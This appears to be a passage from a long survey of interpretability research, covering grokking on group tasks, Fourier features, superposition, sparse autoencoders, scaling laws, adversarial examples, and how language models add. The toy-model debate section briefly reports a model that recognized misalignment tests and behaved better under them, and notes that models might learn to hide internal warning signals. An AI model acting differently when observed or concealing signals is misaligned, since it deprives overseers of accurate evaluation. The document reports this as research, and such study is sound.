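The integers modulo $P$ form a group under addition. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the same set. One element must leave the others unchanged when combined with them, every element must have an inverse that undoes it, and it must not matter where the brackets go. The ways of shuffling a row of cards also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

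The result of two shuffles can depend on which comes first. If three cards start in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BAC and then BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB.

A representation writes each element of a group as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices matches the group's operation. For three cards, we can use the three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier discussion of superposition, numbered counterclockwise. Swapping the first two is a reflection $S$, and swapping the last two is a reflection $T$:

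$$S = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & \sqrt{3} \\ \sqrt{3} & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Doing $S$ and then $T$ gives the product $TS$, a clockwise turn of 120 degrees, while the product $ST$ is a counterclockwise turn. Rotations of a circle alone cannot capture this difference, because they give the same result in either order.

The Fourier basis generalizes to other groups, with irreducible representations in place of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each group element, and it is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller representations. Modular addition has one irreducible representation for each frequency $\omega$, in which the matrix for $a$ is a rotation by the angle $\omega a$.

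### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. The network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and gives candidate $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. With three cards and the matrices above, the right answer scores 2 and the others score 0 or −1. For modular addition, the trace is $2\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which is twice the clock algorithm's score.

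Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on the 120 shuffles of five cards. In the network they studied most closely, traces from two representations explained 85% of the variance in the scores. One representation had four dimensions, and the other had one, which recorded whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The matrices that encode and decode the shuffles had 17 independent directions out of a possible 120, exactly enough for the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix and the single number in the one-dimensional representation. Networks with different random starts learned different representations, and in different orders. The researchers concluded that universality holds only in a weak form, in which all the networks use circuits from the same family but which of those circuits each one learns is arbitrary.

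Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that each shuffle's input to a neuron usually took one of only a few values, depending on which coset the shuffle belonged to. One simple kind of coset contains all the shuffles that move the card in one given place to another given place. Apart from the one-dimensional case, they found no sign that the network multiplied matrices.

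One of their examples is a neuron that helps determine whether the card that starts in place 5 ends in place 1. Suppose shuffle $b$ comes first and $a$ second. The card passes through some intermediate place, and the neuron adds two numbers:

| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from $b$, if it takes the card from place 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from $a$, if it takes the card from here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

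The sum is zero exactly when both shuffles refer to the same intermediate place, which means the card ends in place 1. A ReLU also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together, the two neurons compute the absolute value of the sum, which is zero only if the answer is yes. Five starting places and five final places give 25 such questions, and their answers identify any shuffle of five cards.

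Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing the trained networks. Reversing the signs of both inputs made no difference, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. When they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. The coset account, unlike the matrix account, predicts this improvement.

The scores alone could not settle the dispute, because the two explanations are mathematically related and can fit the same scores. The number of cards that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place is a count of shared cosets, and it is also exactly one more than the trace for the four-dimensional representation. A network that counts cosets therefore produces scores that look as if it had multiplied matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this relation.

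*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* found a structure that both groups had missed. The network's representation moves a finite set of vectors onto one another. For four cards, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For five cards, they can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron takes two vectors from the set, moves them according to the two input shuffles, and computes the difference between how far the results extend along a fixed direction. If both land on the same vector, the difference is zero and the neuron is inactive.

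This explains the evidence on both sides. A shuffle can only move one vector in the set onto another, so each input takes only a few values and is constant on cosets. The weights are concentrated on one representation because the vectors belong to it.

The researchers then turned their explanation into proofs of accuracy, the standard described in the previous section. For 45% of the networks trained on five cards, they could prove an accuracy of at least 95% about three times faster than by trying every input. They could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations, which shows that those explanations left out something a proof needs, though not that they are false. The new explanation may also be incomplete, since more than half of the networks did not get such a strong guarantee.

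McCracken and colleagues favor the coset account and conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, but they have tested this only for modular addition.

### Multiplication looked irregular in the wrong basis

*The Discrete-Log Clock* shows that multiplication modulo a prime seemed to be an exception only because of how researchers had ordered the numbers. With that ordering, earlier work had found that networks trained on the task used every frequency, with none standing out.

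Multiplication modulo a prime is addition in disguise. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through all the nonzero numbers:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The exponent of a number is its discrete logarithm. To multiply 4 by 5, we add their exponents, which are also 4 and 5, and get 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The number with exponent 3 is 6, which matches the direct calculation, since 4 × 5 = 20 is 6 modulo 7.

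A wave in the exponents looks irregular when the numbers are in their usual order. The slowest wave takes the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5 along the table. Reordered for the numbers 1 to 6, these values become 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1. An ordinary Fourier transform of the reordered list shows a mixture of frequencies.

The paper trained a transformer with the same design as Nanda and colleagues' network to multiply modulo 113, then applied both transforms. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding's spectrum was almost flat, and none of the 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency. With the numbers ordered by exponent, the spectrum had four clear peaks, and 496 neurons had more than 85% of their energy at one frequency. One peak corresponded to a wave that alternates between even and odd exponents, and so separates squares modulo 113 from non-squares.

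The paper reports similarly sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, and about 80% of random starts for the prime 113 led to the same mechanism. It does not report deleting the four frequencies and measuring the loss, so the evidence that the network depends on them is weaker than for addition. Still, the case shows that a network can look disorganized only because researchers have analyzed it in the wrong basis. They could find the right one here because they knew which group the task came from.

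### The largest margin

One explanation for why training produces waves uses the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong one. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss further by increasing the margin. Scaling up all the weights would do this, but weight decay penalizes large weights. Training should therefore favor the weights that give the largest margin for their size.

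*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) derived those weights for networks with one hidden layer and squaring in place of the ReLU. For modular addition, each neuron has a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. For other groups, the solution matches the representations Chughtai and colleagues had observed.

A short calculation shows why using all the frequencies gives the largest margin. Let $s$ be the difference between a candidate and the right answer, and let the network divide a total weight of 1 among its frequencies, with $r_f$ for frequency $f$. The candidate's score is then

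$$\sum_f r_f \cos\frac{2\pi f s}{P}.$$

The right answer has $s = 0$ and scores 1. Each cosine sums to zero over all $P$ candidates, so the scores of the $P - 1$ wrong answers sum to −1 and average $-1/(P-1)$, however the network divides the weight. The best wrong answer scores at least this average, so the margin is at most $1 + 1/(P-1)$. When every frequency has equal weight, all wrong answers score the same and the margin reaches this limit.

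For $P = 113$, the largest possible margin is about 1.01, but the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network would give only 0.48 with equal weights. The argument gives a good reason for waves, but it predicts 56 frequencies, and the transformer used only five. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer do learn all the frequencies if they receive each number as a separate input. With a learned embedding or another hidden layer, they learn only a handful, and nobody knows why.

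The theorem's penalty on the weights also differs from ordinary weight decay, as He and colleagues point out in their work on modular addition. The theorem describes only the best solution, which training may not reach.

### How a frequency wins

He and colleagues studied how training arrives at waves. At random initialization, every neuron contains a little of every frequency. They proved for a simplified version of training that these frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the likely winner is the one with the largest initial size and with input and output phases closest to the right relation. They compare this to a lottery, with the random starting weights as the tickets.

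Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived equations that make the competition easy to see. A neuron has three sets of weights, one for $a$, one for $b$ and one for the output. Early in training, each set's amplitude at a given frequency grows in proportion to the product of the other two, while weight decay shrinks it. If the three amplitudes start out equal, with their phases aligned, they share one value $x$ that changes at the rate

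$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Cx^2 - \lambda x,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Because growth depends on the square of the amplitude, a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Take $C = 1$, no weight decay, and two frequencies that start at 0.10 and 0.12. At time 8, they have reached 0.5 and 3. If $\lambda$ is 0.11 instead, the larger one still grows, but the smaller one shrinks toward zero. So weight decay acts as a threshold that a frequency has to exceed at the start in order to survive.

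He and colleagues assume from the start that the weights are waves, so their analysis can't explain why waves are the right description. Wang and colleagues removed this assumption by starting from the training data. For each value $x$ of the first number, they made a table of how often each second number occurs with each answer. In complete, correct data, each second number $y$ occurs with the answer $y + x$, so the table describes a shift by $x$ places. These tables appear in the equations for early training.

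Shifts can be done in any order with the same result, so they share a set of eigenvectors, which are patterns that a shift only multiplies by a constant. Suppose a shift by one place multiplies a pattern by $z$. After $P$ shifts, the pattern is back where it started, so $z^P = 1$. The only patterns that satisfy this are the waves of the Fourier basis (written with complex numbers). The equations for early training therefore separate into independent equations for each frequency.

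The derivation assumes small starting weights and an activation function that is smooth near zero, which the ReLU is not. Wang and colleagues used smooth functions in their main experiments. They trained networks on 80% of the pairs, with 10% of the labels replaced at random. Without weight decay, a network learned all its training examples, including the wrong ones, and failed on the test pairs. With a little weight decay, it learned the wrong labels but still generalized. With five times as much, it generalized and ignored the wrong labels, and with ten times as much, it failed to learn. The same method predicted which frequencies would appear in networks trained on XOR.

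Other results extend these ideas beyond addition. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues, who also developed the lottery account, prove that for any finite group, a simplified form of training almost always leaves each neuron with a single irreducible representation. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that networks that combine a sequence of elements learn the group's Fourier features one after another, the most important first. But the theory cannot yet predict which representations a real network will learn, and according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still discover this only after training.

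### Structure before generalization

If the winning frequencies emerge early, a network that has only memorized its examples should already contain part of the solution. Swaroop (2026) tested this in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, using networks with 256 ReLU neurons and no attention, trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 97. The networks' input weights looked more like square waves than smooth ones, but the phases followed the familiar rule that each neuron's output phase equals the sum of its two input phases.

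Swaroop read off each neuron's main frequency and three phases and used them to build a new network with perfect square waves as input weights, perfect cosines as output weights, and the same amplitude everywhere. Networks trained with 30% wrong labels never generalized, and got only 0.40% of the held-out pairs right at the end of training. The networks rebuilt from them got 95.8% right.

The most relevant result for grokking comes from networks trained on correct labels and saved when they first reached 99% accuracy on their training examples. These networks got almost none of the held-out pairs right, while their rebuilt versions got 85.2% right. Rebuilding networks with random weights gave about 1% accuracy, the same as guessing, so the procedure did not create the solution by itself.

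Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that the algorithm forms gradually before test accuracy improves, but places much of the structure even earlier, at the point of memorization. "Already has" is a little too strong, though, because the weights contained the right frequencies and phases while the rebuilding supplied the rest of the algorithm, including clean waves and equal amplitudes. When Swaroop kept the learned amplitudes and biases, the rebuilt early networks were only 37% to 63% accurate across levels of label noise. Much of grokking may therefore consist of removing whatever obscures the waves.

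The long delay is also avoidable. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the transformer so that its internal vectors always had length 1 and its scores had a fixed limit. On addition and multiplication modulo 113, training and test accuracy then rose together from the start. Forcing attention to be uniform also removed the delay. Yildirim suspects that the delay comes from freedom the network doesn't need, and describes the pizza algorithm as relying heavily on memorization. The uniform-attention result fits this description poorly, since Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm under uniform attention.

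The restriction to vectors of length 1 did not help with shuffles of five cards. The networks learned their training examples perfectly, but none generalized in the time available. Yildirim attributes this to the restriction favoring solutions based on angles, which suit addition around a circle but not a group where order matters.

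## Do the small-model results hold in large language models?

Researchers have tested four predictions from small models in larger networks: that layers hold more features than they have dimensions, that interference between features shrinks at a predictable rate as models get wider, that this interference makes networks easier to fool, and that models that add numbers do so with waves. Researchers specify a toy model's features in advance, but nobody has such a list for a language model, so most of these tests rely on a substitute.

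### More features than dimensions

Overlapping directions are easiest to see at a language model's output. The model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of its final activation vector with that token's direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that Meta's open model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles in that space, so some token directions must overlap. If tokens count as features, this layer has about 30 times as many features as dimensions. Scoring tokens is easier than the toy models' task, though, because the model only needs to score a few plausible next tokens above the rest, and no decoder has to recover all 128,000 scores independently.

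The features in the layers before the output are unknown, and most of the evidence about them comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 latents. Many had a clear meaning, such as DNA sequences or legal language. The same Anthropic team later applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI researchers applied it to GPT-4.

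Researchers choose an autoencoder's number of latents before training, so 4,000 latents do not by themselves show that a layer with 512 neurons held 4,000 features. That conclusion depends on whether the latents match features the model uses. The usual evidence for a match is that the autoencoder reconstructs the activations well and that people can interpret its latents.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how strong this evidence is. They first generated artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They then trained four popular kinds of sparse autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct number of latents and sparsity.

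When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds captured about 67% of the variance in the activations, which would normally be considered a decent reconstruction, but one of them found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth kind, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, found 99.9% of them. When some features were far more common than others, as they probably are in language, all four captured 71% of the variance. The best one found 43% of the directions, and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

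This test was hard because the data had only 100 dimensions. By the compressed-sensing rate $k\ln(n/k)$, reading 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 101 dimensions, ignoring constants, even for an optimization procedure that knows the directions. But the fourth autoencoder succeeded in the first setting, so the directions could be found there, and the other three failed for some other reason.

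Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, the directions that are normally learned stayed fixed at random values. In the second, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or higher. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random.

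The handicapped autoencoders scored surprisingly close to the ordinary ones on three tests. To score interpretability, one language model wrote a description of each latent and another used it to predict which texts would activate the latent. The handicapped autoencoders scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. When a probe had to detect a concept such as sentiment from a single latent, the handicapped autoencoders scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72. The third test was editing, where swapping latents should change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. The handicapped autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

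The looser version produced the best of these results, and it is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which can bring it to a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a true feature. The stricter versions fell behind on some measures. With fully fixed directions, the autoencoder captured 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and its editing scores were between 0.57 and 0.62. So training finds something, but the standard scores are a poor measure of how much. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

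Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, with mixed results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, and that this was mostly false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as latents that track whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team also noticed that larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error. This is some evidence that language models have a great many features, though it doesn't show how many, or whether each has its own direction.

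### Does interference explain why wider models are better?

The loss of a language model falls roughly as a power of its size, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that superposition is an important reason for this pattern.

They trained the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues on features of unequal frequency, often with the $i$-th most common feature active with probability proportional to $1/i^\alpha$. They also controlled superposition directly by changing the weight decay. The networks stored few features with ordinary weight decay, but nearly all of them with a reversed version that pulls every feature direction toward length 1.

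A network without superposition stores the $m$ most common features and drops the others, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it dropped. If there are very many features and $\alpha$ is above 1, this is about

$$\sum_{i>m} \frac{1}{i^\alpha} \approx \frac{m^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}.$$

At $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. How fast the loss falls depends entirely on the data.

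If the network stores everything, the loss comes from overlaps instead. An active feature $j$ adds $w_i \cdot w_j$ to the reading of feature $i$, and the squared error grows with the square of this overlap. For $n$ features spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the average squared overlap is $(n-m)/(m(n-1))$, as in the Welch bound, which is close to $1/m$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. With 10,240 features, it is 0.0099 at a width of 100 and 0.0049 at a width of 200. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss, and the trained networks followed this rule for many different frequency distributions. The loss fell faster when $\alpha$ was above about 1.5, with an exponent near $2(\alpha-1)$. Liu and colleagues can explain the two extremes but not exactly where the change between them happens.

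To test the prediction, they treated tokens as features in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with between 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss with the formula

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of the text itself. The fitted exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. They also inferred an exponent for Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. Its loss falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows as $m^{2.52}$, which gives 0.88 ± 0.06.

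These numbers are evidence against the alternative in which a model stores only its most common features. Token frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1, and for such data the alternative predicts that loss hardly falls as width increases.

They are weaker evidence that superposition is the cause. Liu and colleagues found that the average squared overlap between token directions falls roughly as $1/m$ in the real models, but the same is true of random directions, so this match is little evidence of what training did. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and the theory doesn't cover the loss that comes from limited depth, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that this loss shrinks at a similar rate. They also cite an earlier toy model in which the loss falls as $1/m$ because extra parameters average out noise, rather than because of superposition, but they think that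 model applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.

A more direct test would be to change the amount of superposition in a language model and check whether the loss changes as predicted. Liu and colleagues did this only in the toy model. They suggest that nGPT, an architecture that keeps its internal vectors at length 1 and trains faster than usual, may benefit from stronger superposition. They also expect width to matter less for the largest models, because those above about 70 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth.

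### Adversarial examples

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, asked whether one causes the other.

Among toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, trained at different levels of sparsity, those that stored more features per dimension were easier to fool. The correlation was about 0.99 for the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. With a more powerful attack, the trend held except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

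They then ran the experiment in reverse and found that adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, made the networks store fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared most closely, the average interference was about half as large with adversarial training.

The study's larger network was ResNet18, an image classifier. Nobody can count its features, so the study used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in, on the assumption that more superposition makes activations harder to reconstruct. The error was lower for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18. Attacked images also activated more latents. In the network's last stage, a strong attack that adjusts the image in many small steps raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

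The results of Korznikov and colleagues cast doubt on the stand-in, since an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the true features. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network abandon features that small changes to the input can easily disturb, and a network with fewer features needs less superposition. If so, the fall in superposition could be a side effect of what makes the network robust. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness.

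Stevinson and colleagues avoided the need for autoencoders by studying the last layer of a classifier, where each class has a known direction. They began with a toy network whose inputs are pieces of evidence for different classes. The network has to name the class with the most evidence, but it first compresses the inputs into fewer dimensions than there are classes. To push it from class $s$ to class $t$ with the smallest possible change, an attacker should change the evidence for each class $i$ in proportion to

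$$w_i \cdot (w_t - w_s).$$

Suppose five classes, A to E, lie in that order around a pentagon, and an attacker wants the network to answer B instead of A. The formula gives −0.69 for A, +0.69 for B, +1.12 for C, 0 for D and −1.12 for E. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for C and E more than the evidence for A and B, even though C and E are irrelevant to the attacker's goal. This could explain why adversarial changes to a picture tend to look like noise.

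Attacks found by a standard search closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The toy network also suggests why an attack on one network often works on another. When the training data had no correlations, different networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

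Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on ordinary photographs, with a narrow layer inserted before the output. In one case, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. With ten classes and a two-dimensional layer, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. It fell to 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions.

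The highest correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten scores computed from two numbers can't vary independently. That network also classified only 59% of normal images correctly, compared with 89% for the network with ten dimensions. A version without the narrow layer provides stronger evidence. As the researchers increased weight decay, the number of dimensions occupied by the network's activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that there are other causes. All these larger tests used image classifiers, so they don't show whether the same mechanism matters in language models.

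### Do language models add with waves?

The trigonometric algorithm seems tailored to addition modulo 113, and there was no guarantee that a language model would use anything like it. Ordinary sums don't wrap around, and a language model learns arithmetic from text along with many other skills.

Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models, including GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, also represent numbers with waves of a few frequencies. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), the MLP layers use slow waves to approximate the size of an answer, while the attention layers use fast waves for modular arithmetic, such as working out whether the answer is even.

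Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the same structure as a helix. One component of a number's position grows steadily with the number, and other components go around circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, the model would add six tenths of a turn to nine tenths, giving one and a half turns. This is the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. The steady component indicates that the answer is near 95.

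Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix for $a+b$ in all three models they tested and concluded that all three use the clock algorithm. In the model they examined most closely, MLP layers 14 to 18 seemed to build this helix from the helices for $a$ and $b$, and later layers read the answer from it. At some layers, the nine-parameter helix for $a+b$ accounted for the activations better than 27 directions chosen by principal component analysis.

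The helix is not enough evidence for that conclusion. The clock and pizza algorithms both start with circles for $a$ and $b$ and end with a circle for $a+b$, so finding these circles doesn't show how the model gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues made a similar objection to the original account of modular addition. More generally, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models can learn similar wave-like representations of numbers but differ in the structure that makes those representations usable. In models trained from scratch on addition, whether waves appeared depended on how the tokenizer split numbers. Circles can also come from the text alone, as the circle of months did in Prieto and colleagues' network. The paper cites work that found such circles even in simple word embeddings, which do no arithmetic.

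Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons and concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a much less elegant "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond when the answer falls within a certain range, and another when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the right answer usually gets the highest total.

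Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also found a mixture of methods. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer. Another used features that work like entries in a table, including one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which indicates an answer ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

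These accounts are more compatible than they seem. If a neuron responds to answers ending in 5, its activation repeats every 10 numbers, so a Fourier analysis will show a wave of period 10 and waves with shorter periods. A neuron that responds to a broad range of answers will show up as waves with long periods. Enough of these neurons could therefore produce the spectrum that Zhou and colleagues found, even if no part of the model multiplies sines and cosines.

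The accounts differ on how the model combines the two inputs. The trigonometric algorithm applies one formula to every pair of numbers, while a table stores each pair of digits separately. The network that learned addition modulo 113 had 12,769 pairs to cover, and weight decay penalized memorizing them. The last digits of two ordinary numbers form only 100 pairs, which a language model can easily store in a table. *Close enough?* also cites work by Baeumel and colleagues that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a number like 347 as a single token. That finding fits a table better than a single rotation.

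The replacement tests of Nanda and colleagues settled how the small model does modular addition. For language models, the evidence so far shows that waves are present and affect the answers. The table-like features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are more specific evidence than the helix of how language models add two numbers, but they come from a single model.

### Counting characters along a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related structure for a task that nobody had designed to test arithmetic. To predict the next token in text with a fixed line width, a model has to detect when a line is about to end. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well, although it receives tokens rather than individual characters.

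The model keeps a count of the characters since the last line break. The possible counts lie along a curve that twists through a few dimensions, with nearby counts close together. The model doesn't use a single direction whose activation grows from 1 to 80, or a separate perpendicular direction for each count. Some attention heads rotate the curve of counts to line it up with a similar curve for the line width. The match is best when the count is slightly below the width, so a strong match indicates that little room is left. The model then compares the remaining room with the length of the next word.

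Rotating one curve against another resembles the clock algorithm, and it is encouraging that a large model uses this kind of geometry for a practical purpose. But the result also challenges the usual way of counting features. A sparse autoencoder covers the curve with a series of latents, each active for a range of counts. One could call these separate features in superposition, or a single feature that the model stores along a curve. In the toy model of superposition, features vary independently and interference between them is an error. Here the overlap between neighboring counts carries useful information, such as that 41 is close to 42, much as overlap helped the network of Prieto and colleagues reconstruct related words.

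### The dispute over toy models

If small models suggest good hypotheses but rarely establish what happens in large ones, it isn't obvious how much effort researchers should spend on them. Two essays from December 2025 reach opposite conclusions.

The case against relying on small models comes partly from Neel Nanda, who led the work on addition modulo 113 and now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and his colleagues explain why the team gave up its goal of completely reverse engineering networks. Their list of good places to start a project leaves out toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 small. They argue that these models are so far from current systems that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalize. They accept that individual projects of this kind can be excellent but want a stronger justification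 for them.

They also doubt that the method scales. Language models can spread a feature over several layers, and they increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and calls to outside tools, which a single pass through the network doesn't capture. When researchers delete one part of a large model, other parts may compensate (self-repair), so deletion is less informative than it was in the modulo-113 network. Their overall impression is that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behavior, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. Toy tasks with one neat solution may mislead researchers about how much of a network is clear structure.

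The team now prefers to measure progress on "proxy tasks", practical problems in current models that resemble those it expects in future ones. Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on tests for misaligned behavior, partly because it recognized that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the score rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing a full account of how the model worked, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

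In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the original goal of fully understanding models. Gao works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. He compares practical methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows many mistaken assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so a fix that works now may stop working, and people are more likely to foresee this if they understand why the fix works.

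As evidence, Gao points out that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small completes one type of sentence with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. The heads have 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total, and the explanation left out the MLP layers. Gao's team now trains language models whose parts have few connections, and can explain behaviors of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because the new models are built to be easy to interpret. He plans to build a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1 first, then use the lessons from it to build one at the level of GPT-2.

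Both essays drew replies. One reply to Gao argues that no one could fully understand an AI model, even in principle, because it absorbs more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind. On this view, answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since one would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. Another reply defends Gao by arguing that practical methods have a weakness, because developers who use a warning signal from inside a model to correct its behavior may teach the model to hide the signal. Someone else proposes going back to one-layer models and understanding them completely before adding more layers.

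A critic commenting on the Google DeepMind essay objects that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said what their theories would be good for. Nanda and his colleagues had partly anticipated this objection in the essay. They agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do, because curiosity-driven work is more appealing.

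The objection about hidden structure is the hardest to answer. Gross and colleagues faced this problem even with transformers that only had to find the largest of four numbers. Small errors with no known pattern weakened what they could prove.

The main laboratories have mostly moved toward practical work without dropping the older tools. Anthropic says its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models, for example by training Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. Yet its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and presents a new variety that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. The Alignment Research Center has instead turned to very small models with AlgZoo, a collection of networks that have fewer than 1,500 parameters and still lack a full explanation. Even the Google DeepMind essay makes an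 exception for superposition, the subject of the original toy models, saying that it has stayed relevant, in both storage and computation, for years and across different architectures.

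## Which of these contributions needed formal mathematical training?

Leo Gao and Google DeepMind's interpretability team disagree about how much effort should go into explaining networks completely. Anyone who wants to join that effort faces the more practical question of how much mathematics to learn first.

The mathematics in a result can be a poor guide to what it took to find it. Li and colleagues give a good example alongside their results on computing ANDs. Give every feature a number, and suppose that only features 2 and 5 are active. To store this, expand the polynomial

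$$(y-2)^2(y-5)^2 = y^4 - 14y^3 + 69y^2 - 140y + 100$$

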